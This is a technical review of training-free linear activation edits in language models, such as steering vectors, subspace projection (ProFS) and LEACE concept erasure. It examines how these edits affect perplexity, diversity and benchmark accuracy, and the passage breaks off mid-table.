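# Fluency and capability costs of training-free linear activation edits in language models

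## What closed-form activation edits are and what they can damage

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write, it picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Researchers can change what a model writes, without further training, by altering the numbers inside that calculation while it runs. A closed-form activation edit is an alteration of this kind that also needs no optimiser. Researchers run a few hundred example texts through the model, record the internal numbers, and compute the edit from their averages, covariances or singular vectors. Such edits can make a model less toxic, or shift how honestly it answers, with very little computation. They can also make it repeat itself, predict ordinary text less accurately, or fail exam questions it used to get right. These unintended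 losses are called "collateral damage", and researchers disagree about what causes them.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token of their input into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of four models that Raj edited in *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), has 32 layers, and each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers.

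Each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives this as the reason why people call the running sum the "residual stream". A layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token's vector on its own. In the simplified form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses, with r_ℓ(t) for the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, the update is

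r_{ℓ+1}(t) = r_ℓ(t) + Attn_ℓ(r_ℓ)_t + MLP_ℓ(r_ℓ(t)).

Real layers also contain a normalisation step, which rescales the vector, and several non-linear functions. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the stream as a shared communication channel that components in early layers write to and components in later layers read from. Editing the stream works because a vector added at layer 13 stays in the sum, and all the later layers compute with it. An edit can also disturb functions it was not meant to change, because they use the same channel.

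### How contrast pairs yield a direction or a subspace

To find out which change to make, researchers compare activations on texts that differ in the property they care about. The survey *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces the simplest version to a method named Activation Addition, which subtracts the activation for one prompt from that for its opposite, for example "Hate" from "Love". A single pair is a noisy guide. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) therefore averages over many pairs:

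v = (1/N) Σ (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻),

where h_i⁺ and h_i⁻ are the activations for the two texts of pair i, at the same layer. Whatever the two texts share cancels in the subtraction, and accidental differences tend to average out. What remains is the target property together with anything that regularly accompanies it in the examples. If every refusal in the data opens with an apology, the refusal vector will contain some apology too.

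Raj built such steering vectors from 204 to 900 pairs for each of seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Across 109 settings, the edits raised the probability of the targeted answer by 0.124 on average. Random vectors of the same length and vectors built from the same pairs with shuffled labels had almost no such effect. So the direction carries information about the behaviour, though these tests don't show what else it carries.

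One must also choose which token positions to read the activation from, and the same examples can give different vectors depending on that choice. Raj reads it at the answer's position. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, use the last token of the user's message. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, average over all tokens of the text.

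A property may also occupy several directions. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, stack the individual activation differences between toxic and non-toxic texts as the rows of a matrix instead of averaging them. They remove from each row the component along the average non-toxic activation, which seems to represent very common words that the model needs. Then they apply singular value decomposition, which gives perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the matrix each accounts for. The top k directions v₁, …, v_k span the toxic subspace, and k is the rank of the edit. The matrix P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_kv_kᵀ extracts from any activation h the part Ph that lies in this subspace.

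### Addition, projection and the affine edit

Given a direction or a subspace, there are three basic things to do to an activation h.

Addition: h' = h + αv

Projection: h' = (I − P)h

Affine edit: h' = Ah + b

Addition shifts the activation h by a fixed steering vector v, scaled by a coefficient α, giving h + αv. Projection subtracts the part of h that lies in a chosen subspace, giving (I − P)h, where I is the identity matrix and P is the matrix that projects onto the subspace. For a single direction v of length 1, this becomes h − v(vᵀh), where vᵀh measures how much of v the activation contains. An affine edit multiplies h by a fixed matrix A and adds a fixed vector b, giving Ah + b. Addition is the special case where A = I and b = αv, and projection is the special case where A = I − P and b = 0.

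Much of the earlier literature fits into this last formula. Rodríguez and colleagues rewrote eight published methods as one map, ωa + β, applied to each number a of the activation separately. Six of the eight set ω to 1 and are therefore additions that differ only in how they compute the shift. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, let A be a full matrix, so that each number in the new activation can depend on all the old ones. (Which A and b are best is a problem with its own theory.)

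The edits also suit different tasks. Projection can only remove a component, so it suits concept removal, which stops the model from expressing a property. Addition is the natural choice for concept injection, which makes the model express a property it otherwise would not. Glass and colleagues point out that reversing a projection can amplify the component along v, but has no effect on an activation without that component.

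An example with two numbers instead of 4,096 shows the difference. The activation h = (3, 4) has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, and v = (1, 0). Adding v once gives (4, 4), a change of length 1, or 1/5 of the activation's length. Projecting out v gives (0, 4), a change of length 3, or 3/5. In the affine edit, A halves the first number and b adds 1 to it. The table applies all three edits to this activation and two others, and shows the size of each change relative to the activation's length.

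| Activation | Addition of v | Projection | Affine edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (4, 4), change 1/5 | (0, 4), change 3/5 | (2.5, 4), change 1/10 |
| (0, 4) | (1, 4), change 1/4 | (0, 4), no change | (1, 4), change 1/4 |
| (−3, 4) | (−2, 4), change 1/5 | (0, 4), change 3/5 | (−0.5, 4), change 1/2 |

Addition moves every activation by the same vector, including activations that needed no change. It preserves the distances between activations, so (3, 4) and (−3, 4) are 6 apart before and after the edit. Projection sets the first number to zero, so (3, 4), (−3, 4) and (0, 4) all become (0, 4), and later layers can no longer distinguish them. If the model used the first number for anything besides the target property, the edited activation no longer contains that information.

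Addition has a different weakness, which is that it can make activations much longer. With α = 10, the activation (3, 4) becomes (13, 4), which is nearly three times as long, and later layers may never have received a similar input in training. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes how activations leave their natural range as the strength grows or the edit accumulates over many tokens, and how the text becomes less fluent and more repetitive.

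The figure of 3/5 is higher than one direction's usual share of a vector's length. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically accounts for about 1/64 of the length. But real activations are not spread evenly, and projecting out a direction that most of them share would remove far more, which is why Uppaal and colleagues are careful with the average.

The coefficient α alone is a poor measure of edit strength, because steering vectors and activations both differ in length across layers and models. Raj therefore divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of an unedited activation at the same layer. If the typical length in the example is 5, adding v once has a relative strength of 0.2. Rodríguez and colleagues instead mix the old activation with the edited one, (1 − λ)h + λ(Ah + b), so that strength runs from 0 (no edit) to 1 (the full map). For a projection, this removes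 a fraction λ of the component. For an addition, λ scales the shift as α does, but with a maximum of 1.

### Which edits fold into the weights

Many operations inside a transformer are themselves affine: a layer takes an input z and returns Wz + c, with a weight matrix W and a bias vector c. If an affine edit comes directly after such an operation, the two combine:

A(Wz + c) + b = (AW)z + (Ac + b).

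When an edit Ax + b comes directly after a linear operation Wx + c, one can fold it into the model by replacing the matrix W with AW and the bias c with Ac + b. When the edit comes directly before the operation, the new matrix is WA and the new bias is c + Wb. Zhu and Khalili (2026) give both pairs of formulas in *WAQS* and stress that only affine maps fold exactly. Folding saves computation but does not change the collateral damage, because the folded model produces the same text as the edited one, apart from rounding.

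An edit that adds a constant vector can be folded into a layer's parameters if the layer has a bias or can be given one. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats a steering vector as equivalent to a change in a layer's bias. Glass and colleagues write that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights", which is true of the weight matrix, because it multiplies its input and so cannot supply a constant.

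Projection needs no bias, but folding I − P into one matrix removes the direction only from what that matrix writes to the stream, and the stream is the sum of what all earlier components wrote. Glass and colleagues describe folding it into every matrix that writes to the stream, which means the token embedding, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. The stream then has no component along v, because none of its terms does. Uppaal and colleagues edit only the MLP outputs, from a middle layer upwards, so whatever the attention layers and the lower layers contribute along the toxic directions stays in the stream. Two papers that report "projecting out" a direction can therefore have made rather different edits to the model.

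Some useful refinements cannot be folded into the model's weights. *A Coin Flip Per Token* includes a step that restores the activation to its original length after the addition, and that step depends non-linearly on h. The steering function in *Representation Surgery* changes only activations from texts with the unwanted property, and checking for that property is not an affine operation. These steps must run at every token, though the extra computation may be small.

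### Measures of collateral damage

All the measures below compare the edited model with the same model before the edit. The most common is perplexity. For a text of N tokens x₁, …, x_N it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(x_i | x₁, …, x_{i−1})),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The average of the negative logarithms is 1.386, and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Higher is worse.

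The average negative log-probability inside the exponential is measured in nats per token, and changes in it are easier to compare than changes in perplexity. Uppaal and colleagues report that their edit raised the perplexity of GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, from 29.70 to 32.50 on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. The difference is ln(32.50/29.70) ≈ 0.09 nats per token, which means the edited model gave the correct next token nearly 9 per cent less probability on geometric average. Only the ratio matters, so a rise from 10 to 11 is as large as one from 30 to 33. Raj cautions that because models split text into tokens differently, one should compare changes within a model, not absolute perplexities across models.

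These figures are reference-text perplexity, which measures how well the edited model predicts text that people wrote. For generated-text perplexity, the edited model writes the text and a separate model scores how probable it is. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, use OLMo2-13B for this scoring because an edit changes the edited model's own probabilities in unknown ways. Papers often write just "perplexity" for either measure. Uppaal and colleagues use reference-text perplexity on WikiText-2 for their main results and generated-text perplexity for the fluency column of a comparison with other methods. The two measures can disagree, since generated text that repeats one phrase is easy to predict and can get a good score.

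Lexical diversity is meant to catch repetitive text. The type-token ratio divides the number of different words by the total number of words. "The cat sat on the mat" has five different words out of six, a ratio of 0.83, while one word repeated four times has a ratio of 0.25. Longer texts score lower because common words recur, so compared texts should be of similar length. Macocco and colleagues compute the ratio for each continuation of up to 100 tokens and then average. They also measure the average similarity in meaning between a model's continuations, since a model may avoid repeating words and still write about one subject whatever the prompt.

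Researchers mostly measure damage to knowledge and reasoning with multiple-choice benchmarks, usually MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option exam questions on academic subjects. The damage is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points. Raj measures the change in accuracy on MMLU and two similar tests, takes the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for each, and accepts an edit only if the worst of the three is a drop no larger than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 points. The model doesn't have to write a sentence in these tests, so the scores are only limited evidence about fluency.

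Judge-scored fluency, in which a second language model grades the text, covers that gap. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, use a scale on which 0 means not fluent, 1 somewhat fluent but with noticeable errors or awkward phrasing, and 2 fluent with at most minor problems. They took the approach from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods by Wu and colleagues. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) explains that AxBench's fluency judge receives only the response, without the instruction or the target concept. Fluent text on the wrong subject therefore gets full marks, so a separate judge has to score whether the response addresses the instruction.

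AxBench-style evaluations combine scores for fluency, instruction following and expression of the target concept in a harmonic mean, which is 0 if any of the three is 0. The mean doesn't show which score was low, so the separate scores are more useful for assessing damage. For example, an edit that expresses the concept clearly but in awkward prose (1 for fluency and 2 for the others) gets 1.5, and so does an edit that leaves the prose perfect but expresses the concept only partly.

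Uppaal and colleagues attribute damage largely to poor estimation. In their view, removing the toxic subspace does little harm if it is first separated from the ordinary information mixed in with it. The theory of Singh and colleagues suggests that damage depends on the size of the change, so the safest edit is the smallest one that still brings activations to the target. Yang and colleagues find that stronger edits generally increase both control and damage, which suggests that better estimation may reduce the damage but has not yet eliminated it. Zhu and Khalili blame the use of one fixed vector for every input, which over-corrects some activations and under-corrects others.

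## The view that a well-estimated edit costs little: removing a toxicity subspace

The case that a well-estimated edit does little harm to fluency and capability rests mostly on one method, ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces). Uppaal and colleagues developed it and tested it on toxicity in five models with up to 7 billion parameters. They argue that a model represents toxicity in a few directions, separate from the ones it uses for grammar and subject matter.

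### From example pairs to edited weights

The main experiments use 500 pairs of texts. In each pair, the non-toxic text comes from WikiText-2, and the toxic text comes from a text generator pushed towards toxic language. Some of these "toxic" texts are harmless. In one pair, the non-toxic text is about netball associations adopting a policy, and the "toxic" text is about them cancelling a tournament.

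For each layer from a middle one upwards, ProFS then takes four steps:

1. Subtract the non-toxic activations from the toxic ones, both read at the last token: T⁰ = X⁺ − X⁻. For GPT-2 medium this matrix has 500 rows, one per pair, and 1,024 columns.
2. Centre the matrix by removing the direction of the corpus mean μ, the average non-toxic activation: T = T⁰(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²).
3. Compute the projection matrix P from the top k singular vectors of T. The rank k is 2 for GPT-2 and 10 for the larger models.
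4. Replace the second weight matrix W of the layer's MLP with (I − P)W.

The choice of matrix follows earlier research that treats an MLP as a memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns in the input and the second, the "value" matrix, writes the associated content to the residual stream.

To see what the directions represent, Uppaal and colleagues multiplied each one by the matrix that turns activations into token scores. In GPT-2's layer 14, μ gives the highest scores to commas, "the" and "and". The top two singular vectors give the highest scores to swear words and insults, the third to "disclaimer", "Opinion" and "Statement", and the fourth to "nation", "globalization" and "empire". At this layer, an edit of rank higher than 2 would start to remove subject matter.

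ProFS estimates the toxic subspace from activations but edits weights. Since (I − P)W removes the subspace only from what one MLP writes, the residual stream can still have a large component along a toxic direction. ProFS is therefore a milder edit than projecting the same directions out of the whole stream, and its effect on fluency and capability can't be used to predict the effect of the full projection.

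A second mismatch is that the statistics for all layers come from the unedited model, but after the edit the upper layers receive different activations from those used to compute their P. On GPT-2 this seems to matter little, because the separate effects of editing each layer add up to nearly the effect of editing them all together. An advantage of the method is that the edited model runs at its original speed. The procedure took 16 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 187 seconds for a standard training method.

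### The factor model and flipped labels

Uppaal and colleagues justify these steps with a factor model, which treats each activation as a sum of a few hidden parts. For pair i,

x_i⁺ = a_i⁺μ + Bf_i + B̃f̃_i + u_i⁺

x_i⁻ = a_i⁻μ + B̃f̃_i + u_i⁻

The term in μ is the shared mean, which carries very common words. The columns of B are the toxic directions, and f_i gives the amount of each in text i. B̃f̃_i is the context, meaning the subject both texts share, and u_i is noise. Subtraction cancels the context and centring removes the term in μ, which leaves

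(I − P_μ)(x_i⁺ − x_i⁻) = B\*f_i + g_i,

where P_μ = μμᵀ/‖μ‖², B\* is B without its component along μ, and g_i is the remaining noise. Without noise, the top k singular vectors would span exactly the columns of B\*. With noise, the error of the estimate has a bound:

‖P − P_B\*‖ ≤ C_k ‖G‖ / σ_k(FB\*ᵀ).

The left side runs from 0 for a perfect estimate to 1 when the estimate misses some toxic direction completely. On the right, C_k is a constant, G stacks the noise terms, F stacks the f_i, and σ_k measures how strongly the weakest toxic direction appears in the data. For a single direction and independent noise, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√D, with N pairs and D numbers per activation. For GPT-2 medium, that sum is 0.48 with 5 pairs, 0.17 with 50, 0.08 with 500 and 0.06 with 1,000, so most of the benefit should come from the first few hundred pairs. Measured toxicity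 fits this pattern, falling from 48.00 before the edit to 40.68 with 5 pairs, 30.64 with 50, 26.83 with 500 and 26.62 with 1,000.

The assumption that the two halves of a pair share a context is only roughly true. The halves often diverge in subject, as with the netball associations, and the topic words in the third and fourth singular vectors suggest that some context remains after the subtraction.

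Mislabelled pairs do little harm to the edit. Swapping the labels of a pair turns its row t into −t, but the singular vectors depend only on TᵀT, the sum of ttᵀ over all rows, which stays the same because (−t)(−t)ᵀ = ttᵀ. By contrast, a steering vector computed as the average difference shrinks on average to 1 − 2p of its length when a random fraction p of the labels is wrong, and vanishes when half are wrong. With half the labels flipped, ProFS still reduced toxicity to 28.15. The proof holds μ fixed, whereas in practice a swap also changes which texts enter the average, but the effect is small because toxic and non-toxic texts have almost the same mean direction.

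The same algebra implies that the labels have almost no effect on what ProFS removes, which limits the method. Swapping every label would produce nearly the same edit, because ProFS removes the axes along which the pairs differ most, whatever those axes represent.

### The argued link to direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. It uses gradient descent to make the preferred text more probable and the rejected text less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the original model. Uppaal and colleagues argue that ProFS amounts to a denoised version of a single DPO step.

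Their derivation uses a simplified model with one weight matrix W, in which the probability of token y after an activation x is proportional to exp(w_yᵀWx), where w_y is the output vector for that token. Apart from sign and scale, the gradient for the first DPO step is

Σ_i (w_{y_i⁺} x_i⁺ᵀ − w_{y_i⁻} x_i⁻ᵀ).

Substituting the factor model gives a term in the toxic signal B and unwanted terms in μ, in the context and in the noise. The context doesn't cancel here because it is multiplied by a different output vector for each text. DPO has to average the unwanted terms away over many examples. ProFS explicitly discards μ and uses the singular value decomposition to separate B from the noise.

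In this gradient, the toxic directions are on the side of W that reads the activation, whereas (I − P)W filters the side that writes to the stream. The two therefore match only if the directions that mark toxic input are also close to the output vectors of toxic words. The token lists for the singular vectors make this extra assumption plausible.

Some direct evidence links DPO to the toxic subspace. Uppaal and colleagues computed first-step DPO gradients for GPT-2 and measured the share of their size that lay in this subspace. It was well above the share for a random matrix, and it grew with the number of pairs and in later layers. Finished training may work differently from the first step, however. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025) examined four models, including GPT-2 medium and Mistral 7B, and found that toxic neurons account for only 2.5 to 24 per cent of DPO's effect. The rest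 comes from shifts spread across all MLP neurons. The link could still hold, because many small shifts can add up to a change along a few directions. The study also found that an activation edit along a toxicity representation reduced toxicity more than DPO did while preserving perplexity, which supports the view that such edits can do little damage.

### What the edit costs in five models

Uppaal and colleagues measured toxicity by giving each model 1,199 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations and scoring the continuations with Detoxify, an automatic classifier. They measured reference-text perplexity on WikiText-2. For the larger models, they also averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks of reading comprehension, inference, common sense and science. ProFS used 500 pairs and DPO used 2,000. The toxicity and perplexity figures below are from the method's model card, *ProFS Editing for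 Safety*, and the changes in nats are calculated from them. Mistral-SFT is a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on example conversations.

| Model | Version | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity | Change, nats per token | Seven-task average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | Original | 48.00 | 29.70 | – | – |
| | DPO | 36.36 | 29.86 | +0.01 | – |
| | ProFS | 26.83 | 32.50 | +0.09 | – |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 42.45 | 7.49 | – | 64.23 |
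| | DPO | 36.42 | 7.52 | +0.00 | 64.55 |
| | ProFS | 30.40 | 7.99 | +0.06 | 63.18 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | Original | 33.45 | 8.22 | – | 63.59 |
| | DPO | 23.96 | 8.38 | +0.02 | 63.66 |
| | ProFS | 26.03 | 8.83 | +0.07 | 63.23 |
| OPT 6.7B | Original | 46.47 | 14.67 | – | 51.57 |
| | DPO | 45.31 | 14.37 | −0.02 | 51.55 |
| | ProFS | 43.49 | 13.83 | −0.06 | 51.80 |
| GPT-J 6B | Original | 45.31 | 13.24 | – | 51.92 |
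| | DPO | 43.67 | 13.96 | +0.05 | 52.46 |
| | ProFS | 37.36 | 14.53 | +0.09 | 52.48 |

(For Mistral 7B the paper prints averages of 65.32 for DPO and 63.59 for ProFS, but its own seven task scores average 64.55 and 63.18, as given here. The drop under ProFS is therefore about 1 point, not 0.6.)

ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO in every model except Mistral-SFT, with a quarter of the data. Where ProFS raised log-perplexity, the rise was a modest 0.06 to 0.09 nats per token, which few readers would notice, but log-perplexity was lower with DPO in all of those models. On GPT-2, DPO reduced toxicity by nearly 12 points and raised log-perplexity by about 0.005 nats, while ProFS reduced toxicity by 21 points and raised log-perplexity by 0.09. ProFS clearly saves data and computing time.

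The benefit also varies a good deal. In OPT, toxicity fell by only 3 points, and the model became slightly better at predicting Wikipedia text.

The seven-task averages combine gains on some tasks with losses on others. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, fell by between 0.6 and 2.0 points in all four larger models. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a description, rose in all four. Mistral 7B also lost 3 points on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to. Most of these changes are not much larger than the scores' sampling error, though the drop on BoolQ in all four models looks like more than chance.

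ProFS does better on generated-text perplexity. When the larger GPT-2 XL scored the output, the perplexity of GPT-2 medium's text rose from 18.51 to 19.03 after the edit, almost the same as with DPO (18.97). DExperts, which combines the predictions of several models during generation, reduced toxicity to 13.87 but raised this perplexity to 26.43.

The reference-text figures look better than they otherwise would because the non-toxic examples and the text for the perplexity test both come from WikiText-2. The mean μ is therefore the average direction for encyclopaedic prose, so centring protects the kind of text on which the test measures damage. The edit could damage informal writing or dialogue more without affecting the score.

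### The centring ablation and the source of the damage

Uppaal and colleagues also ran ProFS on GPT-2 without the centring step. Toxicity fell to 9.91, far lower than with centring. But perplexity rose to 94.89, an increase of 1.16 nats per token, compared with 0.09 with centring. The model continued the prompt "Bloody" with "Sunday" and then the string "c0" over and over. Such text contains few insults, so the low toxicity score probably results largely from the damage to the model.

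A single direction causes the damage. Uppaal and colleagues report that μ, the direction for commas and common words, nearly coincides with the first singular vector of the uncentred matrix. A rank-2 edit without centring therefore removes μ and one other direction, while the centred edit removes two toxic ones. The two runs use the same data, layers, rank and operation, so removing μ in place of one toxic direction is enough to break the model. This is the best evidence that damage depends on what an edit removes, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that any rank-2 projection at these layers must be harmful.

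This doesn't settle the matter, because the mean is also the direction along which activations tend to have their largest component, so removing it probably makes a much bigger change to what the MLPs write. The theory of Singh and colleagues, which ties damage to the size of the change, would predict the same collapse. Distinguishing the explanations would require removing either a direction with an equally large component that the model does not need for ordinary text, or one with a small component that it does need.

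Perplexity rose less when the edit was estimated from very few pairs. It was 31.19 with 5 pairs, a rise of 0.05 nats, and 32.50 with 500 pairs. This suggests that sampling error isn't the main source of damage, since it would have made the edits from the fewest pairs the most harmful. The edit from 5 pairs missed much of the toxic subspace but did no special harm, presumably because centring had already protected the mean. "Well-estimated" therefore has to mean that the subspace contains no important ordinary information, which a large sample doesn't guarantee.

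Even the centred subspace captures more than toxicity. The second singular vector, which Uppaal and colleagues classify as toxic, has "really" and "kinda" among its top tokens, along with "damn" and "stupid". "Really" and "kinda" are ordinary casual words that also turn up near insults. Removing the direction should make them less likely too, which may account for part of the remaining 0.09 nats.

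They also checked by hand whether the edit had removed whole subjects along with the toxic vocabulary. An edited Mistral 7B could still explain the history of a common swear word and write about why slurs cause harm. These examples suggest that the model can still discuss toxic language, but they are too few to establish how narrow the edit is.

### Steering vectors from a hundred preference pairs

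Work on adding vectors, as well as on projection, supports the claim that edits with little effect on fluency and capability need little data. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) presents PaLRS, which adds a steering vector built from 100 preference pairs. Each pair holds a preferred and a rejected answer to the same question. One vector comes from pairs about mathematics and another from pairs about programming.

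For each candidate layer and token position, they average the differences between the activations for preferred and rejected answers, as CAA does. They choose the resulting vector that has the largest dot product with the mean activation of the preferred answers and rescale it to the length of that mean. They then multiply it by a coefficient and add it to every token's activation at one layer. The coefficient is therefore roughly the size of the edit relative to the activation, and gains typically turned into losses as it approached 1.

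This selection rule is almost the reverse of centring. ProFS removes the mean direction from its subspace to protect that direction, whereas PaLRS favours vectors with a large component along a mean. The contrast makes sense because PaLRS edits by addition, which leaves the existing information in place. La Cava and Tagarelli decided against projection because preferred and rejected answers typically differ in only a few key tokens, and they expected that removing this difference would disrupt the model.

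They tested the vectors on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They used five other benchmarks, including MMLU, to detect damage. The last two columns of the table give the average relative change over those five.

| Model | GSM8K with maths vector (%) | HumanEval with code vector (%) | Other tests, maths vector | Other tests, code vector |
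|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 34 → 41 | 38 → 48 | −0.9% | +0.4% |
| Llama 3B | 62 → 70 | 60 → 67 | −3.2% | −1.5% |
| Llama 8B | 72 → 82 | 78 → 80 | −0.6% | −0.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 45 → 53 | 15 → 23 | +0.3% | −0.4% |
| OLMo 7B | 75 → 77 | 52 → 60 | −0.7% | −0.5% |

These gains are large and took about 25 seconds of computation on Llama 8B, compared with about 40 minutes for DPO. The vectors did little damage except in Llama 3B, where the maths vector lowered the HellaSwag score by 5 points. In the smaller models, the vectors also hurt performance on each other's subject. For instance, the code vector lowered Llama 3B's GSM8K score from 62 to 57.

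The reported gains are probably somewhat overstated. La Cava and Tagarelli report the best settings from a search over data subsets and coefficients, and if the search used the same test items, picking the best of many noisy scores would exaggerate the improvement. They also used shortened benchmarks with an average estimation error of up to 2 per cent. They measured neither perplexity nor diversity. Solving a mathematics problem or writing a working program requires coherent output, so the scores on those tasks are some evidence that the models remained fluent on them, but not on other tasks.

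### What preference pairs differ in

Both methods find whatever consistently separates the two sides of the pairs. In *DSPA*, Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in general preference data. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, some of which people can interpret. They compared how often each feature was active in the preferred and rejected answers of UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 preference pairs. Discourse and stylistic signals dominated the preference directions.

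Toxicity suits the factor model partly because the main consistent difference within toxicity pairs is the vocabulary one wants to remove. Preference pairs are a problem for the model because the preferred answer may also be better organised, more polite or more detailed. The two answers don't share these qualities, so subtraction doesn't cancel them as it cancels shared context, and they end up in B with the target property. Centring doesn't help, because it removes only the mean. Adding more pairs doesn't help either, because it gives a more precise estimate of the same mixture.

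Adding a vector would then give the model a style along with the preference. Style might even explain some of the vector's success. If the preferred answers in the PaLRS data show more of their working, a vector that encourages this could raise GSM8K scores without encoding anything about correctness. Computing the vector from pairs that match in length and layout and differ only in correctness would show how much of the gain remains. Wedgwood and colleagues studied general conversation, so their finding may apply less to mathematics and code, where correctness is a bigger part of what annotators prefer.

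Their experiments also include a fixed steering vector built from the UltraFeedback pairs, which did harm mainly in open-ended writing. In Gemma-2-9B, the vector left multiple-choice scores almost unchanged, with MMLU moving from 60.0 to 60.4. But the model's score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to open-ended requests, fell from 21.12 to 18.88. The harm isn't uniform, since Gemma-2-2B lost only 0.6 points on AlpacaEval and gained on MT-Bench, a judged test of conversation. Still, stable scores on benchmarks like those in the PaLRS study are weak evidence that a preference vector leaves ordinary prose intact.

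Projection carries a more direct risk because it would delete the stylistic axes themselves. Uppaal and colleagues applied ProFS to general preferences using 500 pairs from a dataset in which GPT-4 had written the preferred answers, so the answers in each pair differ in author as well as in harmlessness. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, favoured the edited Mistral 7B over the unedited one in 78.2 per cent of comparisons, compared with 74.1 per cent for DPO. One published example is a request for help with a phishing website. The edited model replied with a short answer, a long answer, an "even longer" one and an "even, even longer" one, each repeating the one before and adding a clause. The judge preferred this reply to the original model's.

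## The view that the smallest possible change is the safest: optimal linear and affine edits

Uppaal and colleagues try to keep an edit safe by choosing carefully which directions it removes. Other researchers start with a goal, such as making toxic activations resemble non-toxic ones, and look for the edit that achieves it while changing activations as little as possible. They reason that training adapted the later layers to unedited activations, so those layers should behave almost as before if the activations barely change. They usually measure the change by the mean squared distance E‖h' − h‖² over many example texts, and the edit that minimizes it often has an exact formula.

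### LEACE and the smallest edit that erases a label

For concept removal, the formula comes from *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023). Suppose every activation has a label, such as "noun" or "verb". The goal is to edit the activations so that no linear classifier can predict the label from them with a lower loss than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the edited activations have the same mean in every class.

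One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality: for any convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all classes share one mean, that lower bound is the loss of a constant guess, so no linear classifier can beat the best constant guess. In the other half, the means differ, and tilting the classifier slightly along the difference lowers its cross-entropy loss.

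Equal class means are equivalent to zero covariance between activation and label. An affine edit Ah + b turns the covariance matrix Σ_hz into AΣ_hz, so it succeeds exactly when AΣ_hz = 0. Many matrices satisfy this, including A = 0, which deletes everything. The one with the smallest mean squared distance is

A = I − W⁺PW, with b = μ − Aμ,

where μ is the mean activation, W is the whitening matrix (it rescales activations to have equal variance in every direction), W⁺ reverses it, and P projects onto the columns of WΣ_hz. For a label with two values and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, this simplifies to

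h' = h − s · sᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s),

where s is the difference between the two class means. LEACE moves each activation along s, but it decides how far by reading the activation along another direction, Σ⁻¹s. An ordinary projection uses s for both.

This edit is optimal because it replaces each number in the activation with the closest allowed replacement. The replacement can use only combinations of the old numbers that are uncorrelated with the label, so the closest one is the least-squares prediction of the old number from those combinations. Weighting some numbers more than others doesn't change these predictions, and the argument also works in rotated coordinates, so the same edit minimises every distance of the form (h' − h)ᵀM(h' − h) with a fixed matrix M.

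Belrose and colleagues give an example with four activations. Those with label +1 are (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and those with label −1 are (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The second number is always the first plus the label. Projection sets the second number to 0, which gives a mean squared change of (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2. LEACE sets it equal to the first number, which is a good guess at its old value, so the mean squared change is 1. Both edits make the class means equal.

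*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the classes when their means are equal. For example, suppose the score is always 0 in class A, while in class B it is 1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise. Both classes average 0, yet a random member of B outscores a member of A 75 per cent of the time. The later layers of a language model are non-linear, so they may also recover much of what LEACE hides from linear classifiers. LEACE does not specifically protect information that a particular task needs. A variant named SPLINCE protects it by keeping the covariance between the activation and a chosen task label unchanged.

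### Scrubbing parts of speech from every layer

Belrose and colleagues measured how much their edit degrades a language model by erasing part-of-speech information from the input to every transformer layer, a procedure they call "concept scrubbing". They fitted the edits from the bottom layer up, computing each one from activations that the earlier edits had already changed. They used about 4.2 million tokens for fitting and another 4.2 million or so for testing.

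The comparison methods were SAL, an ordinary projection that also makes the class means equal, and a control that projected out as many random directions as the label required. The table gives the average next-token loss in bits per byte of text. The last column is the loss of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
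|---|---|---|---|---|---|
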